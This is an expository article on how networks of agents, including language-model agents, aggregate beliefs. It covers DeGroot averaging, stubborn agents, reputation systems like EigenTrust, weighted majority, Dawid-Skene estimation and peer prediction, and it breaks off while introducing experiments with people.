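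Suppose each agent finds one independent clue about a claim, clues point the right way 60% of the time, and the agents know this. An agent that began undecided now has a belief of either 0.6 or 0.4. If the claim is true, the mean starting belief is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A consensus of 0.52 gives the right verdict but is far too low, because a thousand such clues together make the claim almost certain. If the clues were right only 40% of the time and the agents still believed they were right 60% of the time, the mean would be 0.48, and a larger network would make the wrong verdict more likely.

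With equal influences, the average in this example exceeds 0.5 exactly when more than half of the clues favour the claim. Averaging and then applying a threshold is then the same as taking a majority vote, the subject of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and decide independently. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority among 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and the majority among 101 about 98%, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

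Correlated votes spoil this, and the correlation between pairs of voters is not enough to determine how badly. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits this point to the economist Serguei Kaniovski, and two invented groups illustrate it. In both, each agent is right 60% of the time and any two agents' votes have a correlation of 0.3. In the first group, all agents copy a single agent on 30% of questions and vote independently on the rest, so the majority vote of a large group is right 88% of the time. In the second, each agent is right 87% of the time on ordinary questions and 33% of the time on misleading ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The majority vote of a large group is then right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one, so it is right 50% of the time, less often than a single agent.

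Trust-weighted averaging could work better if more accurate agents got more weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) treats voters' competence as unknown in advance and finds that the theorem is then very unlikely to hold unless more competent voters tend to get more weight. Nothing in the DeGroot model ensures that trust weights track accuracy.

### Passing on verdicts, or confidence

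Agents that pass on only a verdict lose more information than agents that pass on a number. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the standard model, the information cascade. Agents decide one after another, and each sees its own clue and the earlier decisions but not the earlier clues. If the first two agents both choose "true", the third does best to choose "true" whatever its own clue indicates. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing new from the third's choice, so it and every later agent also choose "true". If clues are right 60% of the time and agents break ties by coin toss, an endless line of fully rational agents settles on the right answer about 63% of the time, which is barely better than one agent alone.

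Agents can avoid the trap by choosing less decisively. Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *Sequential Naive Learning*, study agents that see only how many predecessors chose each option. Each agent forms a starting belief from those counts by a version of DeGroot updating, then adjusts it using its own clue. The agents' choices converge to the truth, whatever the quality of the clues, if and only if the agents match probabilities. This means that an agent that believes a claim is true with probability 0.7 chooses "true" 70% of the time instead of always.

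Agents can also combine beliefs in a way that suits yes-or-no claims better than averaging. In *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018), agents apply Bayes' rule to their neighbours' beliefs as if those beliefs were independent. For a claim with even prior odds, this means multiplying the odds. Suppose three agents who all hear one another start at 0.02, 0.8 and 0.8. Their average is 0.54, which is above the threshold for "true". Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.25, because the agent at 0.02 has much stronger evidence than the other two.

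That answer is correct after one round if the evidence is independent. In the next two rounds the agents multiply in the same evidence again, reaching 0.03 and then 0.00004. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan show that such agents generally become certain, and that what they become certain of depends on each agent's evidence and place in the network. Unlike averaging, which leaves the group far too unsure, repeated multiplication makes it far too sure, possibly of something false.

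### One agent that never updates

So far every agent has followed the rule. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, adds a pull towards each agent's own starting belief:

p_i(t) = γ_i p_i(0) + (1 − γ_i) × (sum over j of T_ij p_j(t−1))

The number γ_i, between 0 and 1, measures how stubborn agent i is. At 0 the agent is an ordinary DeGroot updater, and at 1 it never changes its view. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to language-model agents, whose training and fixed instructions may keep pulling them back to the same view.

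A single agent with γ = 1 is enough to defeat the wisdom theorem. Let agent k hold the belief c in every round, let everyone else be a DeGroot updater, and suppose that everyone listens to k directly or through others. Write D(t) for the largest distance between any agent's belief and c after round t. Averaging never increases D. From any agent, a chain of at most n − 1 listening steps leads to k, and it stays there because k listens only to itself. After n − 1 rounds, each agent's belief therefore contains c with a weight of at least w, where w is the smallest positive trust weight in the network raised to the power n − 1. The rest of its weight falls on beliefs no further than D(t) from c. Hence

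D(t + n − 1) ≤ (1 − w) D(t)

and D shrinks to zero. Everybody ends up at c. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, who call such an agent a "bot", prove this for agents that weight their neighbours equally. In the terms of the wisdom theorem, the bot's influence is 1, even if it would have been one in a million had the agent updated like the others.

The result doesn't show how long this takes. If a thousand agents spread their weight equally over everybody, a bot closes about 1% of the gap in ten rounds and needs nearly 700 rounds to halve it. If the bot is the hub of a star network and the others give it half their weight, the gap halves every round.

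An agent that does not update can also lead the group to the truth. When agent 1 read the goldfish research, dropped to 0.02 and went back to averaging, the group converged on about 0.37. If agent 1 stays at 0.02 instead, agent 2 adopts 0.02 in the next round and agent 3 in the round after that. The others don't need to trust agent 1 more than before, though extra trust can speed up convergence in other networks. They would also have followed agent 1 to 0.9 if it had kept believing the myth at that level.

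When two bots disagree, the other agents generally settle at different points between the bots' beliefs. Each agent's final belief is a weighted average of those two beliefs, and the agents' own starting beliefs have no effect.

A little stubbornness in the ordinary agents offers a lot of protection. Suppose n agents, one of them a bot, all spread their weight equally over everybody, and each ordinary agent has γ = 0.2. Solving the equation for its resting point gives the bot's share in the ordinary agents' average belief:

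0.8 / (0.2n + 0.8)

The bot's share is 29% among ten agents, 3.8% among a hundred and 0.4% among a thousand. Without this stubbornness, it would be 100% in every case. But stubbornness also causes lasting disagreement, and each agent keeps a fifth of its own starting error. Even without a bot, no agent in such a network is ever more accurate than a plain mean of 25 independent agents. Abedini and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which stubborn agents resist manipulation but have trouble reaching consensus.

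### Forceful agents that still listen a little

*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) studies agents that meet in random pairs. When two ordinary agents meet, both adopt the average of their beliefs. A forceful agent sometimes moves the other agent's belief towards its own without changing its own, but even forceful agents update occasionally.

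With that small concession, all beliefs again converge on a single value with probability 1, although that value depends partly on the order in which agents happen to meet. Without forceful agents, it would be exactly the plain mean of the starting beliefs.

A simplified version shows how much the occasional listening is worth. Suppose any two agents are equally likely to meet, and one forceful agent always moves the other halfway but moves itself in only a share q of its meetings. By the accounting rule from the proof of the wisdom theorem, its expected influence is

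1 / (1 + q(n − 1))

An agent that listens in 1% of its meetings has half of all influence in a network of 100 agents, 9% in a network of 1,000 and 1% in a network of 10,000. An agent that never listens (q = 0) has all of the influence, whatever the size of the network.

The speed of agreement matters when some agents are forceful, although it has no bearing on truth among ordinary averagers. Acemoglu and colleagues bound the distance between the expected influences and equal ones by the average amount of forceful influence divided by 1 − λ₂, where λ₂ is calculated from the underlying pattern of meetings. A forceful agent in a network that mixes quickly takes in the views of the whole group before its own view has spread far, whereas one in a network of tight clusters hears mostly from agents it has already persuaded. If the number of forceful agents is fixed and each has limited reach, the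 harm they do shrinks toward zero as a quickly mixing network grows.

A forceful agent's position matters too. In one example, two groups of three agents are joined by a single link. If the agent at one end of that link is forceful towards the agent at the other end, everyone in the forceful agent's group has an expected influence of about 21%, including the two members with no direct link to the other group. Everyone in the other group has 12.5%. If the forceful link is inside one of the groups instead, the forceful agent has about 20%, the agent it influences has about 14%, and the other four each have an equal one-sixth share, or about 17%.

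### Agents that start with no opinion

Golub and Jackson also assume that every agent starts with some evidence. In Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, only a few agents, the "seeds", do. The rest stay silent until a neighbour has an opinion, adopt the first one they hear, and then average as usual. (If several neighbours speak up at once, they take the mean.)

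A seed's influence then depends roughly on how many agents hear from it first, with better-connected agents counting for more. Suppose 300 agents form a ring and three seeds sit ten places apart. The middle seed reaches about ten agents before the other seeds do, so it gets about 3% of the influence and the outer two get about 48% each. The consensus is then equivalent to an average of about 2.1 independent agents instead of 3. If the seeds were evenly spaced, each would have a third of the influence.

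Banerjee and colleagues construct a network in which one seed ends up with nearly all the influence, even though no agent has more than three links and the network easily passes Golub and Jackson's test. The network is a very large ring with a branching tree inside it, connected to the ring at evenly spaced points. Nearly all agents, and so nearly all seeds, are on the ring. The first opinion to reach the tree crosses it in a few steps and reaches points all around the ring long before the other seeds' opinions have travelled far.

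Real networks seem to fall well short of this. The researchers simulated the process on the social networks of 75 Indian villages and found that the networks lost an average of 22.4% of the information with randomly placed seeds and 34.4% with clustered ones. They also prove that the variance stays within a constant factor of the best possible in several standard kinds of random network. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, responding to an earlier version of the work, argue that clustering does no harm if agents pass on their confidence as well as their opinion. Their agents still count repeated information as new evidence, but a seed's influence depends only on the strength of its evidence and its own place in the network, not on how close the other seeds are.

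### A rule that limits the damage

Amir and colleagues propose limiting the influence of bots with a small change to the averaging rule. Under their ε-DeGroot rule, an agent keeps its belief if it is within a small margin ε of its neighbours' average. Otherwise it moves toward their average only until the difference is ε. With ε = 0.05 and neighbours averaging 0.60, an agent at 0.30 moves to 0.55, and an agent at 0.57 does not move.

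Suppose a long line of agents all start at 0.3, each listens to the neighbour on either side, and a bot at one end stays fixed at 0.9. Under DeGroot updating, every agent eventually reaches 0.9. Under the new rule with ε = 0.05, the agent next to the bot settles at 0.6 and the next one at 0.4. The third agent's neighbours then average 0.35, which is within ε of its own 0.3, so it never moves, and neither do the agents beyond it.

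Amir and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. For any required accuracy and reliability, there is an ε small enough that every agent beyond a certain distance from all bots achieves both. Small systematic distortions in how agents perceive their neighbours' beliefs, up to 0.9ε, also do not prevent learning under ε-DeGroot. Under DeGroot, if every agent perceives its neighbours' beliefs as 0.01 higher than they are, beliefs rise by 0.01 a round without end, or until they hit the top of the scale.

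The proof requires networks in which the number of neighbours has a fixed limit and the number of agents within a given distance grows slowly with that distance, as on a grid. This excludes star networks and networks in which almost any agent can be reached in a few steps. The rule also does not correct shared errors, because agents that all start near 0.1 stay near 0.1.

### Evidence that keeps arriving

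In all these models, agents receive evidence only once, at the start. In a model by Ali Jadbabaie, Pooya Molavi, Alvaro Sandroni and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi, each agent receives a new piece of evidence in every round, updates its own belief by Bayes' rule, and then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs from the previous round.

A false consensus is no longer stable. Suppose every agent gives a false claim a probability of 0.9, and new clues are right 60% of the time. A clue against the claim lowers an agent's own belief to 0.86, and a clue in favour raises it to 0.93. Clues against are more common, so the average belief falls to about 0.887 before the agents mix their beliefs again. New clues keep pulling the average down for as long as the consensus is wrong. In a strongly connected network where agents give themselves some weight, beliefs reach the truth if the agents' evidence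 together distinguishes it from the alternatives. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan point out that influential agents do not bias the final belief in this model.

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure* (2019) finds that when agents misjudge how their evidence relates to the truth, learning requires further conditions and has several weak points. An agent that never updates also distorts the beliefs of agents that trust it. If a listener gives a tenth of its weight to a bot whose belief in a false claim stays at 0.9, the listener's own belief in that claim can never fall below 0.09.

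Repeated evidence helps less when the truth keeps changing, because old opinions reflect outdated information. Dasaratha and colleagues find that agents can track a moving target almost as well as possible if their neighbours have evidence of different quality and the agents correct for what those neighbours have in common. Agents that ignore the overlap track it less accurately. Giving everybody better evidence can make a group less accurate if it also makes their evidence alike.

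### An AI system that feeds beliefs back

An AI system that learns from a population and then advises it creates a further loop. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such a system to the DeGroot model. Its output a(t) is a single number that moves towards a weighted average of the agents' beliefs:

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) × (sum over i of α_i p_i(t))

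The training weight α_i is agent i's share in the data, and a low ρ means that the system refreshes quickly. Agent i gives the system a weight of β_i and its neighbours the rest:

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) × (sum over j of T_ij p_j(t)) + β_i a(t)

Beliefs still reach a consensus. The benchmark is the plain mean of all starting beliefs, which lies close to the truth only because the model assumes independent, unbiased errors. Neither the AI system nor averaging would remove a bias common to everyone.

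Acemoglu and colleagues then divide the population into a majority and a minority that each talk mostly among themselves. Take a majority twice the size of the minority, with any two members of the same group five times as likely to be in contact as two members of different groups. The majority makes up 67% of the agents but has 76% of the influence without any AI. Now add a system whose training data represent both groups in proportion. By the paper's formula, the majority's influence becomes:

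| How fast the system refreshes | Everyone gives it 30% of their weight | Majority gives it 10%, minority 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 71% | 78% |
| Slow (ρ = 0.99) | 67% | 67% |

The slow system works well because its first output is an average of the starting beliefs, before anyone has repeated anything, and its later outputs stay close to that average. The fast system keeps taking in its own earlier output and beliefs that already repeat the majority's views. Whether it helps depends on who uses it. When the minority relies on it heavily and the majority hardly at all, the result is worse than with no AI, even if the data is perfectly representative.

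The paper's main theorem generalises this. If the system refreshes faster than some threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across all possible networks and patterns of use. If it refreshes more slowly, a range of choices does. Giving the minority extra weight does not reliably help. With light use of the system, it helps when the two groups are moderately separate, but overcorrects when they mix freely and fails when they hardly talk.

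Smaller, specialised systems do better in the model than a single general one. When each group has first-hand evidence on a different topic, giving each topic its own system, trained only on the informed group, always improves on having no system. Replacing both specialised systems with a general one makes the result worse on at least one topic. Part of this advantage, though, comes from how the model treats ignorance. Agents with no evidence on a topic start with a belief of zero, and a general system that learns from them treats those zeros as opinions. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, agents with no evidence stay silent.

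## Theory: trust weights with and without checked outcomes

For trust to follow reliability, agents need some signal for adjusting their trust weights. That signal could be agreement, other agents' trust or a record of past accuracy.

Under DeGroot updating, the weights respond to no signal at all:

T_ij(t+1) = T_ij(t)

Golub and Jackson call their own model "rigid" for this reason. If the weights favour bad sources, no number of failures changes them.

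### Trusting those who agree

In Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, agents listen only to those whose beliefs are already close to their own. Under this "bounded confidence" rule, the weights change every round:

T_ij(t) = 1/N_i(t) if |p_i(t) − p_j(t)| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here ε is the largest difference an agent tolerates, and N_i(t) is the number of agents within ε of agent i, including itself.

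Suppose five agents estimate the share of trained goldfish that still respond, and the true value is again 0.7. They start at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.70, and ε is 0.2. After one round, the low three are at 0.15 and the high two at 0.675, and the estimates stop changing. With equal DeGroot weights, all five would have met at 0.36. Bounded confidence kept the two well-informed agents close to the true value, but it also prevented them from correcting the other three.

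Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 agents with random starting opinions between 0 and 1. In single runs from the same starting opinions, ε = 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, ε = 0.15 left two camps, and ε = 0.25 produced consensus. Agents at the extremes have neighbours on one side only, so they move inward and bunch together. The bunches then attract agents from the middle until a gap wider than ε opens. When all agents have the same ε, such a gap never closes. If agents listen further upward than downward, the consensus shifts upward. The true value is not part of the model, so it has no effect on these outcomes.

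In a later paper, Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added a direct pull towards the truth, μ:

p_i(t+1) = α_i μ + (1 − α_i) × (average of the beliefs agent i listens to)

They proved that, under weak conditions on the averaging, everyone reaches the truth if every α_i is above zero, however small. When every agent's pull toward the truth is at least α, the largest error shrinks by at least a fraction α every round, because an average of beliefs is never further from the truth μ than the worst of them. With α = 0.01, the largest error halves within 69 rounds. Under certain conditions, even one truth-seeking agent can lead all the others to the truth. The pull must come from outside the averaging, such as from experiments or records.

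### Trust passed on by other agents

An agent that has never dealt with a source can ask others about it. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed such a rule for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were offering fake files. Each peer rates its downloads. Let R_ij be the number of satisfactory downloads that peer i has had from peer j, minus the unsatisfactory ones. Peer i's trust in peer j is then

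C_ij = max(R_ij, 0) / (sum over k of max(R_ik, 0))

A peer's EigenTrust score is the sum of the trust that others place in it, weighted by their own scores. In symbols, s = sC, which is the equation for influence with C in place of T. The score therefore equals the influence the peer would have if all the peers averaged their beliefs using the weights in C.

A group of malicious peers can exploit this by rating one another highly and everyone else badly. Suppose honest peers give such a group 5% of their trust and get none back. The group is then a closed group, and it ends up with all the trust in the network. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by naming a few "pre-trusted" peers, such as the network's designers, and giving them a fixed share a of the trust in every round:

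s_j ← (1 − a) × (sum over i of s_i C_ij) + a g_j

where g_j is peer j's share of the pre-trust. If all pre-trusted peers are honest and a = 0.1, the malicious group's share in the example falls from 100% to 31%. With a = 0.2 it falls to 17%. PageRank has a similar term, which represents a web surfer who sometimes jumps to a random page instead of following a link. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake downloads, even when up to 70% of the peers were colluding.

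Those ratings were based on more than opinion, because a peer that downloads a file can open it and see whether it works. EigenTrust spreads the results of such checks to peers that did not make them. But the formula is the same if the ratings record only whether one agent liked another's answer. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes existing public registries where users of AI agents can post feedback. The value of the resulting scores depends on what the feedback is based on.

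The formula also gives a peer with a bad record a trust score of zero, the same as a stranger. Because the trust each peer assigns to others adds up to 1, two equally trusted sources may both be excellent or both mediocre.

### Trust earned by past accuracy

If someone reveals the right answer after each claim, agents can score one another directly. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, analysed a rule of this kind for combining the predictions of n sources. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each yes-or-no claim, the group adopts the answer with the greater total weight. Once the correct answer is known, each source that was wrong has its weight cut:

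w_j ← β w_j if source j was wrong, and w_j is unchanged if it was right

The factor β is less than 1 and is often set to one half. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the trust weights.

Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives a short proof that the group cannot make many more mistakes than its best member. Let M be the number of mistakes the group makes and m the number its best source makes, with β = 1/2. The total weight starts at n. Whenever the group is wrong, sources with at least half of the total weight were wrong, and their weights are halved, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. After M group mistakes it is at most n(3/4)^M. The best source alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and this cannot exceed the total. Hence (1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, and taking logarithms gives

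M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n)

If one of a thousand agents makes only five mistakes, the group makes at most 36, no matter how many claims it considers or how bad the other 999 agents are. With a million agents, the limit is 60. The proof doesn't assume independence or anything about how the claims arise, so the limit also holds when agents share errors or collude.

The guarantee compares the group with its best single member. If that member is wrong on more than about 41% of claims, the bound exceeds the number of claims and is uninformative. A plain majority vote among many independent agents, each right 60% of the time, would do much better than this bound suggests. Littlestone and Warmuth show that choosing a member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, brings the group's long-run error rate as close as desired to that of its best member. According to *Optimal Prediction Using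 Expert Advice* (2023), the best possible randomised method has half the mistake bound of the best deterministic one.

An agent may also earn trust and then become unreliable. If it has made ten fewer mistakes than every other agent, its weight is 1,024 times each of theirs, and it can mislead the group repeatedly before it loses that lead. Littlestone and Warmuth address this by no longer cutting any weight that has fallen below a small share of the total, so that other agents can take over sooner.

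The algorithm needs a verified outcome for every claim. Checking only some of them still works if the choice is random and agents cannot tell in advance which claims it will include. If a fraction q of claims is checked, the group's mistakes on checked claims average q times its mistakes overall, and the same goes for the best agent. The bound on the expected number of mistakes then becomes

2.41 (m + (log₂ n)/q)

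With a thousand agents, a best agent that makes five mistakes, and one claim in ten checked, the bound is about 252 mistakes, compared with 36 when every claim is checked. The increase is large, but it does not grow with the number of claims.

### Averagers that learn whom to trust

Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics*, combines feedback of this kind with DeGroot updating. Agents discuss one topic after another and average their beliefs on each until they settle. The truth about the topic, μ, then comes out, and every agent raises its trust in those that were close to it:

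T_ij ← T_ij + δ if |p_j − μ| < η, and T_ij is unchanged otherwise

Each agent then rescales its weights to sum to 1. The margin η defines "close". It matters whether p_j is defined as agent j's starting belief on the topic or its final one.

If all agents are unbiased, either choice leads a large group to the truth after enough topics. Eger, who doubts that people are unbiased, put each of 16 general-knowledge questions to more than 100 people. The median answer was within 10% of the truth on only half of the questions.

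When some agents are biased, feedback can still leave the consensus wrong. In Eger's main example, 20 of 100 agents are experts whose starting beliefs centre on the truth. Another 40 start 3 units too low on average, and the last 40 start 1 unit too high. Every starting belief also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If agents score starting beliefs, each agent's influence becomes proportional to how often its starting belief falls within the margin, η = 0.25, of the truth. This happens on about 20% of topics for experts, 12% for the agents that start too high, and 0.2% for those that start too low. The experts end up with 44% of the influence and the agents that start too high with 55%, so the consensus is about 0.51 too high on average, however many topics the group discusses.

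Scoring final beliefs is worse. Once the agents reach consensus on a topic, they are all right or all wrong together, so the score can't show which of them knew the answer before the discussion. Every success raises trust in every agent equally. Each agent's influence therefore drifts towards 1/100, and the consensus is 0.8 too low.

Lucky guesses on a single topic can leave an expert with little influence. In another example, one agent always knows the answer and 49 others guess at random between 0 and 1. The true value is 0, and any answer below 0.2 counts as close. Every agent at first listens only to itself, so the first topic does reveal individual beliefs. About ten guessers will typically land below 0.2 on that topic, and the chance that none do is about 1 in 56,000. Those who do gain as much trust as the expert. If agents also stop adjusting their trust weights when everybody is right,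 the expert then holds about one eleventh of the influence on every later topic.

Eger also proves that a large enough biased group can bring the error of the consensus arbitrarily close to the group's own average error. If the group that starts 1 unit too high had 400 members instead of 40, the consensus would be about 0.92 too high. If two hostile groups each adopt the opposite of what the other believes, some agents may end up arbitrarily far from the truth even when the starting evidence is accurate.

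In the main example, the agents receive the information they need but use it poorly. They act in good faith, in Eger's phrase, and treat every miss as random noise. After 100 topics, they could see that the third group's errors average about +1, and could then subtract 1 from its estimates. Halving an agent's weight for each miss, as in weighted majority, would also help. An average expert misses about 80 topics in 100 and an average member of the third group about 88, so the expert would end up with roughly 200 times as much weight. But most of the weight would go to the few experts with the luckiest records, so less of the experts' noise would cancel.

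### Two worlds with the same reports

Without checked outcomes, no rule for setting trust weights can be right in every case. Agents could make the same reports about a claim whether it is true or false. A rule that receives only the reports must return the same verdict either way, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. This holds however the rule calculates trust weights and however many rounds it runs, because the weights depend only on the reports. Randomizing the verdict does not help, because a rule that answers "true" with probability v errs with probability 1 − v when the claim is true and v when it is false, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more.

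In statistical terms, the truth is not identifiable from the reports alone. Identifying it requires either assuming that one of the worlds is less likely or finding an input that differs between them. Such an input could be a verified outcome, or a report that contains its own means of checking, such as a proof or a program with tests, provided that some agent checks it.

Suppose five agents each answer "true" or "false" to ten claims about fish care. On claims 1 to 4, all five are right. On claims 5 to 10, agents 1, 2 and 3 give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same faulty handbook, while agents 4 and 5 are right. In the mirror world, the answers are identical, but the handbook is correct and agents 4 and 5 have the faulty source.

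Let agreement set the trust, so that each agent's weight is the share of claims on which it sided with the majority. Agents 1, 2 and 3 get a weight of 1 each, and agents 4 and 5 get 0.4. Someone then looks up the answers to a few of the disputed claims, and each agent's weight is halved for every error found:

| Stage | Weight of agents 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Weight of agents 4 and 5 (each) | Combined share of agents 1, 2 and 3 |
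|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trust | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| After scoring agreement | 1 | 0.4 | 79% |
| One disputed claim checked | 0.5 | 0.4 | 65% |
| Two checked | 0.25 | 0.4 | 48% |
| Three checked | 0.125 | 0.4 | 32% |

Two checks are enough to change the group's verdict on the remaining disputed claims, though in the mirror world the same two checks would have confirmed that verdict.

The reversal would be much harder if the effect of agreement on the weights had compounded. Suppose the agents had halved an agent's weight each time it disagreed with the majority. This is the weighted majority algorithm with the group's own verdict in place of the correct answer. Agents 1, 2 and 3 would then hold 99% of the weight, and overturning them would take seven checks, but only six claims are in dispute. If the weights were reset to equal, one check would be enough.

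EigenTrust gives a different result from the same reports. Agents 1 and 4 agree on four claims and disagree on six, so if agents rate one another by agreement, neither trusts the other at all. The network splits into two closed groups, one containing agent 1 and the other agent 4, and the choice of pre-trusted agents determines how trust is divided between them. If only one agent is pre-trusted, whether agent 1 or agent 4, that agent's group gets all the trust.

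Disagreement still helps show which claims to check, since checking claims 1 to 4 would have changed nothing. But if all five agents had shared an error, they would not have disagreed about it, and only checking an undisputed claim could have found it.

### Estimating reliability without answers

The best reply to this argument is that the mirror world is often implausible and a few reasonable assumptions exclude it. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often doctors err when several assess the same patients and nobody knows the correct assessments. The method starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority's, and uses these answers to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to doctors with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

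A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Let a_i be the probability that agent i is right, whether the claim is true or false, and let x_i = 2a_i − 1, so that x_i is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If the agents' errors are independent given the truth, agents i and j agree with probability (1 + x_i x_j)/2. The agreement rate between each pair therefore reveals the product m_ij = x_i x_j, and three agents are enough to separate the factors:

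x_1² = m_12 m_13 / m_23

Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, agents 1 and 3 on 66%, and agents 2 and 3 on 62%. The products x_1x_2, x_1x_3 and x_2x_3 are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so x_1² is 0.64 and x_1 is 0.8. This means agent 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for agent 2 and 70% for agent 3, all without checking any claims.

The square root could also be −0.8, in which case the agents are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and would agree exactly as often. This is the mirror world again, and the method excludes it by assuming that the agents beat chance on average. Checking one answer can strongly support that assumption. If all three agents give the same answer and it proves correct, that result is 84 times as likely under the first set of accuracies as under the second.

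Independence matters more. The formula gives contradictory estimates for the five fish-care agents. Using agents 1, 2 and 4, it estimates that agents 1 and 2 are always right and agent 4 is right 40% of the time. Using agents 4, 5 and 1, it estimates that agents 4 and 5 are always right and agent 1 is right 40% of the time. In both versions, the agents beat chance on average. If we fit the model to all five agents, the version in which the majority is right is about 840 times as likely as the other, because it requires only two agents, rather than three, to have made the same errors by coincidence.

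If agents 4 and 5 were each right 40% of the time and erred independently, they would agree on about 52% of claims, and on all ten only about once in 700 such sets. A careful statistician could therefore detect a shared error from the reports, but not tell which agents have it. Treating each group as a single source doesn't help because it leaves only two sources, and the method needs three. MiniRep, Zhang and colleagues' reputation system for groups of language-model agents, limits the combined influence of agents that run the same model, but it still bases an agent's score partly on its agreement with the others and uses no known answers.

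### Paying for honest reports

Dawid and Skene take the reports as given. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, gives agents a reason to report honestly when nobody can check their reports. It pays each agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report. If the others are honest and an agent's own evidence is its best guide to theirs, the agent can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly.

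Simply paying for agreement would encourage everybody to answer "true" every time. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013, in which an agent's payment depends on the difference between two rates:

(how often it matches a peer on the same claim) − (how often their answers match on different claims)

An agent that always answers "true" now earns nothing, because it matches its peers equally often either way. Agents that look into each claim earn more, as long as the truth is what makes their answers similar.

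The fish-care agents show how peer prediction can reward a shared error. Suppose each answers "true" half the time, so that answers to different claims match about half the time. Two agents from the same group then each earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per claim when compared with each other, and two from different groups each earn 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Averaged over all four peers, agents 1, 2 and 3 earn 0.2 each, and agents 4 and 5 earn 0.05 each. If agent 4 knew what the faulty handbook said, it could raise its payment to 0.35 by repeating the error. Peer prediction can make agents report what they believe, but it doesn't protect against a false belief that most of them share, and it may give those who know better a reason to repeat that belief.

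In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues published a related method that can sometimes overrule a mistaken majority. They asked people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know better also know that the mistake is common, so the correct answer can be more popular than predicted even if most people get it wrong.

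The same method could work for the goldfish myth. Suppose three agents believe it and expect 90% of agents to agree, while two reject it and expect 70% to believe it. The average prediction is that 82% will believe it, but only 60% do, so the method selects "false" using only the agents' reports. But a mistaken minority who know that most agents disagree with them could give the same answers and predictions, and the method would then choose their view. It works only if the agents who foresee disagreement tend to be better informed.

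### What takes the place of a check

All these methods rely on something besides the reports. Even past accuracy helps in judging new claims only if agents are about as reliable on them as they were on the checked ones.

| Method | What determines trust | What has to be true for trust to follow reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Whoever set them | The weights were right from the start |
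| Bounded confidence | Closeness to the listener's own belief | The listener already starts near the truth |
| EigenTrust | Ratings, weighted by the raters' own scores | The ratings rest on real checks, and the pre-trusted agents are honest |
| Weighted majority | Errors on checked claims | Past accuracy carries over to new claims |
| Eger's rule | Closeness to the revealed truth | Past accuracy carries over, and misses reflect noise, not bias |
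| Dawid and Skene | The pattern of agreement among all agents | Errors are independent given the truth, and agents beat chance on average |
| Peer prediction | Matching peers more often than coincidence would produce | The truth is what makes honest answers similar |
| Choosing the surprisingly popular answer | Answers compared with predictions of others' answers | Better-informed agents are better at foreseeing disagreement |

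## Experiments with people

Researchers have tested repeated averaging on people by letting members of a group see one another's guesses about a question over several rounds. Participants start with separate information, either random clues from the researchers or their own general knowledge. They don't learn the right answer until the exchange is over, but the researchers know it from the start, so the researchers can measure how people revise their beliefs and whether the revisions bring them closer to the truth.

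### Averaging or careful inference

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, compared DeGroot updating with Bayesian reasoning among 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 university students in Mexico City. They showed each group of seven participants two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue and the other with two yellow and five blue, then picked one bag at random. Each participant received a private clue that pointed to the right bag with probability 5/7. Everyone guessed which bag had been picked, saw their network neighbours' guesses, and guessed again, for six rounds on average.

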